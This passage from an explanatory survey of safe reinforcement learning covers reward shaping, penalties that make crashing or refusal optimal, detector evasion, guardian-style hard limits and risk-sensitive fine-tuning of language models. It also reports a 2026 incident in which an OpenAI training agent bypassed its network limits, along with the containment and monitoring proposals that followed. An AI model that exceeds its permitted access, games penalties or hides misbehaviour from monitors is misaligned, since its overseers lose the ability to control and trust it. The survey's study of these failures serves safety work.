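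The agent calculates a fear score from a learned model's predictions over the next few steps:

fear = β · predicted cost + (1 − β) · predicted uncertainty

Unlike the intrinsic fear described earlier, this score doesn't come from a classifier trained on past catastrophes. The expert takes over when fear is above a threshold that depends on curiosity, which here means the error in predicting the latest state:

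threshold = τ_max − ρ · (τ_max − τ_min)

Here ρ is the prediction error rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose τ_max is 0.8, τ_min is 0.3 and the fear score is 0.5. On a familiar road with ρ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.75 and the agent keeps driving. On an unfamiliar road with ρ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.35 and the expert takes over. The expert may be a person, a set of rules or another trained policy. The agent later imitates the expert's actions, especially those it estimates to be better than its own.

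This gets the timing right, because novelty now makes the agent most cautious when it has the least experience. However, the agent can only calculate the prediction error after a surprising step, so the first warning has to come from the fear score. For that score, Hu and colleagues measure uncertainty by averaging the noise that each network in an ensemble predicts, but this average mainly reflects inherent randomness. Disagreement between the networks would better measure what the agent has yet to learn.

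Hu and colleagues tested the trained agents on 100 traffic scenarios based on recordings from Waymo, a self-driving car company. When they made the traffic more dangerous, their agent crashed in 13.2% of scenarios, compared with 29.0% for an earlier fear-based method and 43.8% for a standard algorithm. Its average speed was about 5% lower than the standard algorithm's. In a separate test, they switched the agents to a new route partway through training. Fear and takeovers rose at first and then declined, and their agent's collision rate rose less than the others'.

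The expert probably accounts for much of this improvement. In the route test, the expert was a policy already trained on the same route, and neither competitor had such help. Hu and colleagues also don't compare their adjustable threshold with a fixed one, so the experiments can't show how much curiosity contributed. They describe the system as a practical way to reduce risk that doesn't guarantee absolute safety.

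### How the designs compare

The studies used different tasks and measures of harm, so their figures can't be ranked against each other.

| Design | Harm during training | Task performance | Needed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: penalty plus curiosity | Smaller impacts, no fixed limit | Learned as fast as without a penalty | Force sensors and a scale of acceptable impacts |
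| Moldovan and Abbeel: a way back | Chance of return at least δ, if beliefs are right | Better exploration than standard methods, possibly suboptimal | Beliefs that include the real hazards |
| As and colleagues: uncertainty as reward and risk | Expected cost within the limit in theory, fewer violations with neural networks | Near-optimal in the end, possibly poor while exploring | Safe starting policies and known costs |
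| Wendl and colleagues: backup policy | Within the cost limit in tests | About double the backup policy's reward on the real car | A backup policy that is cautious everywhere |
| Vignola and colleagues: sampled models | Within the cost limit in tests | Faster than ActSafe on the pendulum | A rough model and a policy that is safe under it |
| Hu and colleagues: surprise triggers takeover | Smaller rise in collisions after a route change, no guarantee | Fewest crashes in altered traffic, slightly slower | An expert that can take over in time |

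The designs with the strongest safety results also require the most prior knowledge. Huang and colleagues' robotic hand needed the least, but it learned from real impacts. For a robot near a stairwell, a safe starting policy and a map of the hazard seem much more valuable than a better curiosity bonus.

Even the proofs for the last three algorithms with a cost limit don't rule out a catastrophe, because they limit only the average cost. Setting the limit to zero doesn't help, because normally distributed noise can in principle push the robot any distance, so every policy has some chance of a fall and none can meet the limit. Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues both leave limits on individual states, and safe learning without resets between episodes, for future work.

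## How safety terms in the reward create new failures

A safety term in the reward changes the return of every policy, including policies the designer never considered. The agent may then get the highest return by staying still or even by crashing. Researchers can design a term that never changes which policy is best, but such a term therefore cannot make the best policy safer.

### A bicycle that went in circles

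Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because part of each circle led towards the goal and earned the reward again.

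Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a short row of positions. Each step loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100, with no discounting. If every step forwards earns an extra 3 points, it gains 2 overall, while a step back still loses 1. A bicycle that alternates between the two gains 1 point per pair of steps, so if it continues long enough, it earns more than it could by reaching the goal.

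A safety bonus can reward a robot for repeatedly approaching a hazard. If the robot loses 1 point per step but gains 3 points for each step away from a stairwell, it can earn points indefinitely by walking up to the edge and back. Subtracting 3 points for each step towards the stairwell fixes this. The bonus and the penalty then cancel over any loop, leaving only the 1-point loss per step.

### The shaping theorem

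Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this balance into a general rule. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds to the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that a term of this form leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potentials the designer picks. The reason is that nearly all the potentials cancel when the agent adds up its rewards. Over three steps, the extra terms are

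(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. An episode of N steps therefore has the return

new return = old return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The last term depends only on where the episode starts, so it is the same for every policy. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that the term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero in an episode that never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

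The same cancellation applies to action values. Under any policy, the new value of an action is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). If two actions in a state with a potential of 3 were worth 8 and 5, they become worth 5 and 2, so they still differ by 3. Klassen points out that nearly optimal policies therefore stay nearly optimal too.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the rewards, any other kind of change can make the agent learn a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Such a change may be harmless in some tasks, but its form doesn't guarantee that.

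### Where the episode ends

Most training uses episodes that end, so γᴺΦ(s_N) doesn't vanish. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a starting state with zero potential, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent prefers the ending with no reward.

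The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. Dropping the shaping term on the last step isn't enough, because the sum would then end with the potential of the second-to-last state, which can also differ between policies. When a time limit cuts an episode short, the agent's final state gets zero potential in that episode, but it can keep its usual potential in others. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes the same correction for curiosity bonuses.

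Suppose that, under this rule, the square at the edge of the stairwell has a potential of −20, all others have zero, and there is no discounting. The robot loses 20 points when it steps onto the edge and regains them when it steps back. It also regains them if it falls, because the fall ends the episode at a potential of zero. The robot still loses the 100 points that the original reward deducts for a fall, but the shaping term adds nothing to that deterrent.

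### Caution that wears off

Most safety penalties don't have the potential-based form, because designers add them to change the best policy. In the first staircase example, the original reward favours the short route, and no choice of potentials can make the robot prefer the detour. Designers can test whether a penalty has this form by adding it up over loops that return to their starting state. Without discounting, a potential-based term always totals zero. A penalty for each step in a danger zone fails this test because its total is negative over any loop that enters the zone.

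A potential can still make the robot more careful while it learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with the shaping term makes the same updates as an agent without it that uses the potentials as its initial Q-values. Suppose the robot starts with a value of −20 for every action at the edge and zero elsewhere. The first time it steps onto the edge, the target for that step is −1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −19. With a learning rate of 0.5, its estimate for the step drops to −9.5, so it becomes wary of the edge without having fallen.

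But once the robot is on the edge, stepping back and stepping over both have an initial value of −20, so it has no reason to prefer one to the other. A potential that depends on the action as well as the state could distinguish them. However, according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the designer then has to adjust the learned values to account for the potential, or the guarantee no longer holds.

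The designer also has to know roughly where the danger is. The caution is temporary by design. If the short route along the edge earns the most under the original reward, a robot that keeps exploring will return to it. A robot that stops exploring too soon may keep to the detour, since the theorem covers only the best policy, which the robot may not find in a limited time.

In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method for converting arbitrary reward terms into a form that leaves the best policy unchanged, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the method can still change it. They suggested reducing the extra term's weight to zero by the end of training instead. For a safety penalty, this removes the protection just before the agent starts its real work, so the approach suits a designer who trusts the original reward and wants help only during learning.

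Many of the safety terms described earlier, such as a fear classifier or an adjustable penalty weight, also change as the agent learns. Grześ notes that potentials may change during learning under fairly mild conditions. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) reviews twelve families of adaptive-reward methods and concludes that researchers have not resolved how the speed of adaptation affects the stability of learning.

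### When crashing is the best option

The following example shows how much damage an ordinary penalty can do. A delivery robot has to cross a factory aisle. Crossing takes 20 steps and earns 10 points, and each step costs 0.1 to discourage delay. A crash costs 1 point and ends the episode. If the robot waits, the episode ends after 100 steps. Without discounting, the returns are:

- crossing: 10 − 20 × 0.1 = 8
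- crashing on the first step: −1 − 0.1 = −1.1
- waiting: −100 × 0.1 = −10

Without a danger penalty, the robot crosses. The designer then adds a penalty of 0.6 for each step the robot spends in the aisle and for the step on which it crashes. This lowers the total reward for crossing from 8 to −4, but it lowers the total for crashing at once only from −1.1 to −1.7, so the best policy is now to drive straight into the nearest obstacle.

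The penalty accumulates until the episode ends, which gives the robot a reason to end it. Here, crashing becomes the best option once the penalty exceeds about 0.48 per step. The designer might see the crash rate rise and respond by raising the danger penalty, which would make crashing even more attractive relative to crossing.

The table shows what happens when the designer changes the numbers. The last row uses a potential of −5 in the aisle and 0 at the start and wherever an episode ends.

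| Reward | Cross | Crash at once | Wait | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | −1.1 | −10 | Cross |
| Danger penalty of 0.6 | −4 | −1.7 | −10 | Crash |
| Danger penalty of 0.6, crash costs 4 | −4 | −4.7 | −10 | Cross |
| Danger penalty of 1, crash costs 10 | −12 | −11.1 | −10 | Wait |
| Potential-based term | 8 | −1.1 | −10 | Cross |

Raising the crash penalty above 3.3 solves the problem when the danger penalty is 0.6. Finding such numbers is another form of the sizing problem described earlier, in which the designer must now balance two penalties against each other and against the reward for crossing.

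An ordinary danger penalty lacks the final penalty that the shaping theorem requires, so a robot can gain by ending the episode early. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the robot receives a penalty of 0.6 on every step, wherever it is. A potential of 60 in every state would produce this penalty, because 0.99 × 60 − 60 = −0.6. But the final state must have a potential of zero, so the penalty on the last step has to be 60. This equals the discounted total of a 0.6 penalty on every step forever, so it removes the advantage of ending the episode early.

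### Refusing to act

Waiting is the best policy in the fourth row of the table. It would also be the best policy at a danger penalty of 0.6 if waiting carried no penalty, since crossing would earn −4 and waiting 0. A designer can discourage waiting by raising the penalty for each time step, but this also makes crashing more attractive. At a penalty of 0.3 per step, waiting earns −30, crossing −8, and crashing immediately only −1.9.

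Agents also fail to act when acting would earn reward. Huang and colleagues' robotic hand, for example, avoided all contact because it received the penalty before it found the reward.

The remedy depends on which of these two causes is at work. If the agent hasn't found the rewarding behaviour, better exploration can help, as curiosity about the penalty helped the hand. A potential that rises towards the goal could also help, without changing the best policy. If refusal is the best policy under the reward, more exploration won't stop the agent refusing, and the designer has to change the reward or take the penalty out of it.

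A constrained objective removes it, but the result depends on what the designer counts as a cost. Suppose the robot must average at most 10 steps of danger per episode. Crossing takes 20 such steps, crashing immediately takes one, and waiting takes none. The robot gets the highest return within the limit by crossing in 9 of every 19 episodes and crashing in the other 10, which averages 3.2 points. Crossing half the time and waiting the other half would also meet the limit but average −1.

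If the constraint instead limits crashes to zero, the robot crosses every time and earns 8. But the robot must then crash to learn what to avoid. A designer could use a potential to steer the robot away from danger while it learns and count actual crashes in the constraint, though someone must still identify dangerous states in advance.

### Avoiding the detector

A penalty depends on a measurement, and the agent can sometimes lower the measurement without reducing the danger. Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess. It might switch off its vision, cover the mess, or hide from people who could point out new messes.

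The crossing robot could do something similar without tampering with anything. Suppose its danger sensor faces forwards, and the robot can also cross in reverse, which takes 30 steps. In reverse, the sensor registers nothing, so the return is 10 − 3 = 7, compared with −4 for crossing forwards. Reversing is still the best option even if one reverse crossing in five ends in a crash. If the crashes happen halfway, after 15 steps, the average return is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × (−2.5) = 5.1. Before the designer added the penalty, the robot crossed forwards without crashing.

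Learned detectors have blind spots, and training the agent effectively searches for them. Suppose a detector flags 990 of a thousand dangerous shortcuts. The ten it misses carry no penalty, so a robot that tries enough routes will settle on one of them, even though the detector is 99% accurate on these shortcuts.

The designer can retrain the detector on new accidents, as Lipton and colleagues' intrinsic fear does, but each blind spot may then cause at least one accident before it is corrected. A camera on the factory ceiling would be harder for the robot to evade, but it requires extra equipment that can have blind spots too. A separate cost signal doesn't help by itself, because a constraint that uses the same forward-facing sensor also allows the robot to reverse.

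A potential that depends on the sensor reading would remove the incentive to cover the sensor, because the robot would gain points when the reading dropped but lose them by the end of the episode. It would also regain any points it lost when the reading rose, so the potential would provide no lasting deterrent against actions that raise the reading.

Amodei and colleagues' examples are hypothetical. The closest experimental result described so far is the robotic hand that earned its curiosity reward while hardly touching the block, though that reward was a bonus rather than a penalty.

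### Moving the harm elsewhere

An agent can also avoid a penalty entirely and still do damage that the penalty doesn't cover. Amodei and colleagues argue that a reward that covers only one aspect of the environment implicitly gives no value to the others. The agent will then cause a major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task.

Suppose a vase stands in the robot's way on the 20-step route, and the designer deducts 2 points for knocking it over. That route now earns 6 points, while a 22-step route that scrapes the wall earns 7.8 and a 25-step route that damages nothing earns 7.5. The robot scrapes the wall every day to gain 0.3 points. The designer can add a penalty for scraping the wall, but may not be able to list every fragile thing in a building. A hard rule against touching the vase would also leave unlisted objects unprotected.

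Amodei and colleagues suggest learning a general penalty for side effects from many tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so what one learns about side effects might transfer to the other. This would require training on many tasks in which someone can already recognise the damage. They also suggest making the agent uncertain about its reward, with a prior belief that random changes are more likely to be bad than good. They tested neither proposal.

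### Side-effect penalties and undoing good work

A designer could penalise change itself instead of listing fragile objects. A *side-effect penalty* measures how much the agent has changed the world relative to some baseline, and the choice of baseline determines how the agent misbehaves.

The most obvious baseline is the state of the world at the start. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent penalized for departures from this baseline would resist all change, including natural change and the actions of other people. If somebody moved a chair, the agent would have a reason to move it back.

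A better baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This removes the chair from the calculation, but it gives the agent an incentive for *offsetting*, which means completing its task and then cancelling the consequences. Suppose a robot earns 10 points, once, for closing a window before a storm. Without the robot, the rain would have soaked the carpet. The robot loses 3 points if the carpet's condition in the evening differs from that baseline.

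If the robot leaves the window closed, the carpet stays dry, but the penalty for having an effect applies and the total is 7. The robot gets a higher total, 9.8, if it reopens the window after collecting its reward for protecting the carpet. The carpet is then ruined, as it would have been without the robot, so the robot avoids the penalty and loses only 0.2 for the extra steps.

The designer can prevent this by moving the baseline forward in time, so that each action is compared with doing nothing from that moment on. Closing the window brings a penalty of 3, because it will keep the carpet dry. After that, doing nothing means leaving the window closed, so opening it would bring another penalty of 3 and reduce the total reward to 3.8. The robot leaves it closed and gets 7.

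But this baseline also discourages the robot from clearing up after itself. Suppose it turns on a tap to fill a bucket, and the room will flood if the tap keeps running. Once the tap is on, doing nothing leads to a flood, so turning it off counts as a side effect and incurs a penalty of 3. The earlier baseline gave the robot a reason to turn it off, because the room would have stayed dry if the robot had never acted. Neither baseline distinguishes undoing harm from undoing a benefit. Both require a model good enough to predict what would happen without the robot.

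Doing nothing isn't always harmless. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box. They suggest comparing the agent with a policy known to be safe but to perform poorly. This keeps the robot from dropping the box, but the designer has to supply the policy, as in several designs in the previous section. The result also depends on how the designer measures distance between states, since a spinning fan may count as either constant or constantly changing.

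Amodei and colleagues also consider penalising the agent's power to affect things, so that a robot would keep a bucket of water away from delicate electronics even if it didn't plan to spill the water. *Empowerment*, a common measure of such power, is the amount of information that an agent's possible actions can carry about its future state. Some researchers add empowerment to the reward as a curiosity bonus, but here the designer would subtract it.

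Empowerment is a poor measure of harm. A button that cuts off electricity to a million homes gives a robot at most one bit of empowerment, because the robot can only choose between two outcomes. A person who writes down everything the robot does gives it a great deal of empowerment but almost no impact.

Penalising power can also lead the agent to destroy things. A robot that can break a vase might break it at once so that it no longer has the option. Suppose the penalty for having the option is 0.1 per step and the episode lasts 100 steps. The robot then loses about 10 points by leaving the vase intact, so it gains by smashing the vase immediately unless the penalty for a broken vase is nearly as large. A penalty that continues until something bad happens gives the agent a reason to make it happen, as in the crossing problem.

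Amodei and colleagues treat side effects as a proxy for harm to other people, since a side effect that everyone likes is not a problem. An agent that understood what people wanted would not need a baseline. In 2016, they judged that practical systems were still far from modeling people this well.

### Hard limits outside the reward

If penalties interact with the reward in so many ways, a designer may prefer to keep the limit out of the reward altogether. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, divide the system into a learner, which pursues only the task reward and exploration, and a guardian, which enforces a safety rule. The rule g(s, a) equals 1 for every permitted action and 0 for every forbidden one. At each step:

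1. The learner proposes an action.
2. The guardian replaces it with the nearest permitted action, or leaves it alone if it is already permitted.
3. The robot carries out the permitted action, and the learner stores what happened.

In the crossing example, a rule against driving into obstacles leaves the robot with only crossing, which earns 8, and waiting, which earns −10. Because there is no danger penalty, the robot has no reason to prefer crashing or refusing to move over crossing.

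Blocking actions isn't enough if the learner still uses their estimated values in its updates. Suppose the best permitted action in the next square is worth 8, while a forbidden one has an unfounded estimate of 30. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of −1, ordinary Q-learning uses the higher value, so its target is −1 + 0.9 × 30 = 26. The robot can never try the forbidden action, so experience never corrects the estimate, and the error spreads to earlier squares. Cai and colleagues therefore compute the target from permitted actions only, which gives −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2.

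They tested this precaution on three Atari games against an agent that had the same guardian but calculated its targets in the ordinary way. That agent's score rose at first and then collapsed, and its TD errors grew without settling. It still went about as long as the full system before its first safety violation. An agent can therefore keep to its safety rule while losing the ability to do its task.

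The collapse doesn't seem inevitable. In a separate comparison on five games, an agent that only blocked forbidden actions outscored an unprotected agent in every game, and the full system scored higher still. The full system also beat a constrained method with an adjustable penalty in all five games, by 7% in Hero and by 59% in Bank Heist. It visited a wider range of states than the other safety methods and nearly as wide a range as an unprotected agent, which is evidence that hard limits don't have to make an agent explore much less.

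The evidence on safety is weaker. In the submarine game Seaquest, the full system's median time to its first violation was 9,634 steps, compared with 4,156 for the best alternative. If the guardian blocked every forbidden action, there should have been no violations, so either the test included dangers that the rule didn't cover or the learned policy ran without the guardian. The results also need independent confirmation because the paper gives the system's Seaquest score as 7,245 in one comparison and 3,062 in another without explaining the difference, and two of its figures still have placeholder captions.

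Cai and colleagues prove that the value estimates converge to the best values achievable with permitted actions. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and at least one permitted action in every state. A robot sliding on a wet floor may have no safe action left. The rule would need to forbid the earlier step that led there, and somebody would have to know how far the robot slides.

The proof also takes the rule as given. Someone has to write that rule, and the robot can still cause any harm the rule omits. If the rule relies on the forward-facing sensor from the earlier example, the robot can still reverse across the aisle.

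The learner also never experiences the forbidden actions, so it doesn't learn to avoid them by itself. It may take one on its first day without the guardian, just as the robot in the first section, which trained behind a railing, might fall once the railing is gone. The guardian therefore has to stay in place for as long as the learner operates.

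## Risk and curiosity terms in the training of language models

Language models also learn partly by trial and error, and researchers have tried both risk measures and curiosity bonuses in this training. The state is the text so far, the action is the next *token* (a word or part of a word), and an episode ends when the model finishes its answer. The reward usually comes only at the end, as a score for the whole answer.

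In maths and programming, software can often check whether an answer is correct. For qualities such as politeness or harmlessness, developers often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which has three stages:

1. The model trains on examples of good text. The result is the reference model.
2. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. If two answers score 2 and 1, it predicts that people will prefer the first with probability exp(2)/(exp(2) + exp(1)) ≈ 73%.
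3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The third stage also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

r − λ · log( π(answer) / π_ref(answer) )

Here π and π_ref are the probabilities that the current model and the reference model give to the answer. With λ = 0.1, an answer that is ten times as likely under the current model as under the reference model loses 0.23 points.

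A language model explores by sampling each token from its current probabilities, so it gives varied answers to the same prompt. This is softmax exploration with tokens as actions. If the model only writes text for a scoring program, a toxic trial answer does little harm because nobody has to read it. Safety during training matters much more for a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, because it takes real actions.

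### Training on the worst answers

Ordinary RLHF maximises the average score, so many good answers can offset a few very harmful ones. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) instead aimed to maximise CVaR, the average score of the worst fraction α of answers. Their algorithm uses every answer in the batch at first, then gradually drops the highest-scoring ones until only the worst fraction remains. With 100 answers per batch and α = 0.4, it ends up learning from the lowest-scoring 40. The gradual start addresses the blindness to success described earlier.

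GPT-2, a small model with 117 million parameters, was trained to complete film reviews positively and to continue text from two collections, Jigsaw and RealToxicityPrompts, without toxicity. The table gives average scores for the worst prompts in a sample of 5,000; higher scores are better.

| Task | GPT-2 | RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
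| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The improvements over RLHF on the two toxicity tasks are several times larger than the variation between three training runs. The film-review result is less certain, because the standard deviations there were 0.37 and 0.51. On GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, risk-averse training raised the film-review score from −1.51 to −1.11, but in a single run.

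These averages measure how the models respond to difficult prompts, but not how often a model answers a harmless prompt with something toxic. The method can miss such answers because it ranks the whole batch together. Suppose half the prompts are hostile and the answers to them all score below −1. Answers to the harmless prompts score 2, except for one in fifty, which scores −0.5. With α = 0.4, the worst 40% of the batch consists entirely of answers to hostile prompts, so the final updates leave out the bad answers to harmless ones.

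### One model with adjustable caution

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by calculating CVaR separately for each prompt. They also train one model for many levels of caution. During training, the algorithm picks α at random, and a small network converts it into a blend of five sets of parameter adjustments. The operator can then change α without retraining the model. The adjustments add about 1% to the number of parameters and 8% to the training time.

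The main experiments used a model with only 70 million parameters. One task measured harmfulness across 19 categories, with higher scores for safer answers. For the worst fifth of answers, the average scores were:

- −2.83 for the original model
- 0.98 when the prompt told the original model how cautious to be
- 5.57 after risk-averse training with α fixed at 0.9, which is close to training on the average
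- 8.48 with α fixed at 0.1
- 8.54 for the adjustable model, set to α = 0.2

Training on something close to the average therefore left the worst answers much more harmful. But the adjustable model was hardly better than the one with α fixed at 0.1. Even over the worst 80% of answers, where less caution might have helped, they scored 9.19 and 9.14 respectively, a smaller difference than the variation between runs. Adjusting α seemed more useful for film reviews, where the corresponding scores were 0.90 and 0.79, although those results varied a lot between runs.

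A model can learn to get high scores from the scoring network without becoming safer, so Liu and colleagues also had a different language model judge the answers. Models trained separately for each level of caution won between 49% and 56% of comparisons with the adjustable model, so the adjustable model was nearly as good by this measure too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would be valuable.

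### What the extra caution costs

Chaudhary and colleagues found that risk-averse training made the model slightly less fluent. They measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts a given text less well. A perplexity of 44 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 44 equally likely words. On a fixed set of positive reviews, perplexity was 44.3 after ordinary RLHF and 47.4 after risk-averse training, an increase of 7%. Making the training more cautious by reducing α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76, but also raised perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

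This measure can't show whether a model's own answers make sense, because every model is tested on the same reviews. One prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off after "The acting". The risk-averse model continues with "was fantastic and I loved", which gets a better sentiment score but makes the review contradict itself.

Chatbots can also *over-refuse*, turning down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. A harmlessness score alone can't detect this, since a model that refused every request would score high. Liu and colleagues warn that excessive caution can make a model less helpful, but the scores above measure only harmfulness, so they don't show whether a smaller α leads to more refusals.

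### Turning the risk parameter the other way

When a model is learning to solve hard problems, a rare success can be more informative than a rare failure. Training to maximize average reward can make the model more reliable on problems it already solves but leave it unable to solve others that it used to solve occasionally.

Suppose a model solves an easy problem on 90% of attempts and a hard one on 1%, and training changes these rates to 100% and zero. The average success rate rises from 45.5% to 50%, but the trained model can no longer solve the hard problem. With a hundred attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve the easy one and would have a 63% chance of solving the hard one. Researchers measure this ability with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

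A risk-seeking objective gives extra weight to the best outcomes. With exponential utility, the designer only has to change the sign of β. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and the model succeeds with probability p, the utility is

U = (1/β) · log(1 − p + p · exp(β))

The table shows how fast U rises as p increases.

| β | Problem solved 1% of the time | Problem solved 90% of the time |
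|---|---|---|
| −2 (risk-averse) | 0.44 | 1.95 |
| Near 0 (average) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (risk-seeking) | 3.00 | 0.47 |

With a negative β, the model gains most by eliminating the last failures on a task it usually gets right, which suits safety because being harmless 90% of the time isn't good enough. With a positive β, it gains most by making a rare success more common.

*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) tested RS-GRPO, a risk-seeking version of GRPO, on five language models and six benchmarks, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. GRPO is a standard algorithm that generates several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With more than 256 attempts, at least three of the models solved fewer problems after GRPO training than before it. RS-GRPO consistently beat GRPO and raised those models above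 their original performance.

For two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, RS-GRPO still did no better than the original model when given many attempts. The paper suggests that the best policy may have been too far from the starting point, so training settled on a nearby one. Risk-seeking training therefore doesn't always preserve or widen a model's range of solutions.

*RiskPO* (2025), which also trains models on tasks with checkable answers, describes the aim of risk-sensitive learning as shaping the whole distribution of rewards, so a designer doesn't have to choose between the upper and lower tails.

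### A bonus for surprising answers

A curiosity bonus can also encourage varied solutions. *CDE* (2025) rewards a model for writing answers that are surprising under its own predictions, as measured by perplexity. The method does not need to count previous answers or use a separate network to predict them.

A model can always surprise itself by writing nonsense, much as the robot could with the television's remote control. *CDE* therefore limits the bonus to a fraction of the original reward:

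bonus = min( s · surprise, |r|/κ )

The scaling factor s determines how quickly the bonus reaches its limit, and κ sets the limit. Suppose κ = 4 and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. With the bonus, a surprising correct answer can earn at most 1.25. A wrong answer that earns 0 gets no bonus, and one that earns −1 can rise only to −0.75, still far below any correct answer.

The limit keeps the model focused on correctness, but it protects people only if the original reward accounts for harm. Suppose an agent with a command line solves a task by an unusual method that deletes somebody's files. If the reward depends only on solving the task, the agent receives the full reward and may also get a bonus for originality.

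### More solutions or fewer accidents

Better exploration on a benchmark is not evidence of safer exploration. Pass@1024 counts a problem as solved if any of 1,024 attempts succeeds, so failed attempts don't lower the score. If an agent with real tools does damage on one attempt in a thousand, it has a 64% chance of doing damage at least once in 1,024 attempts.

A designer who wants both wide exploration and caution needs separate scores for success and harm, because one β applied to one reward can't be both positive and negative. With separate scores, training could favor rare successes while a constraint limits the worst harm. ORAC, described earlier, uses a similar combination.

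### A training run that went beyond its limits

In September 2026, OpenAI paused a training run after an agent bypassed its network limits. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company said the reward signal had "already correctly penalised this behaviour". The penalty didn't prevent the behaviour, perhaps because the agent hadn't tried the action before or because the penalty was too small to outweigh the expected reward.

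The run also failed to stop automatically. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools, and said it would not resume training the model involved.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, a comprehensive argument about risk, supported by evidence, of the kind that other safety-critical industries use. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts of the proposal:

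- Alignment training should avoid rewarding models for cheating, and the scoring programs should penalise attempts to exploit the training environment.
- Containment should keep models inside isolated systems, which developers repeatedly attack to find weaknesses.
- Monitoring should detect misbehaviour as it happens and be able to pause a run before it causes harm.

The proposal also recommends that automated scoring programs not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If they saw it, training could teach the model to hide signs of misbehaviour from the people or programs that monitor its reasoning. Penalising a robot through a sensor it can avoid carries the same danger.

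OpenAI's proposed guidelines would require several senior managers to review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of a model inside or outside the company.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. An earlier review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards,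 but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, explains that the company relies more heavily on containment and monitoring during training because it is less certain at that stage that a model is aligned. In December, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed requiring companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that their proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the thresholds.

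None of these measures is a risk-sensitive objective or a curiosity bonus. The closest is the penalty for exploiting the training environment, but that is an ordinary safety penalty. OpenAI's plans don't show what other developers do. A risk-averse objective could give penalised episodes more weight in later updates, but only after some had happened, whereas containment can block an action the agent has never tried.

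## What surveys of the field conclude

The 2015 survey by García and Fernández divides safe reinforcement learning methods into those that change what the agent maximises and those that keep the usual objective but change how the agent explores. Later reviews still use this classification. Since 2015, researchers have moved away from risk measures and towards explicit limits on harm, often with safeguards that work while the agent is acting.

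### Two branches of safe reinforcement learning

The table extends this classification to newer methods from the earlier sections.

| Branch | Group | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation criterion | Worst case | Heger's Q̂-learning, Gaskett's pessimistic Q-learning |
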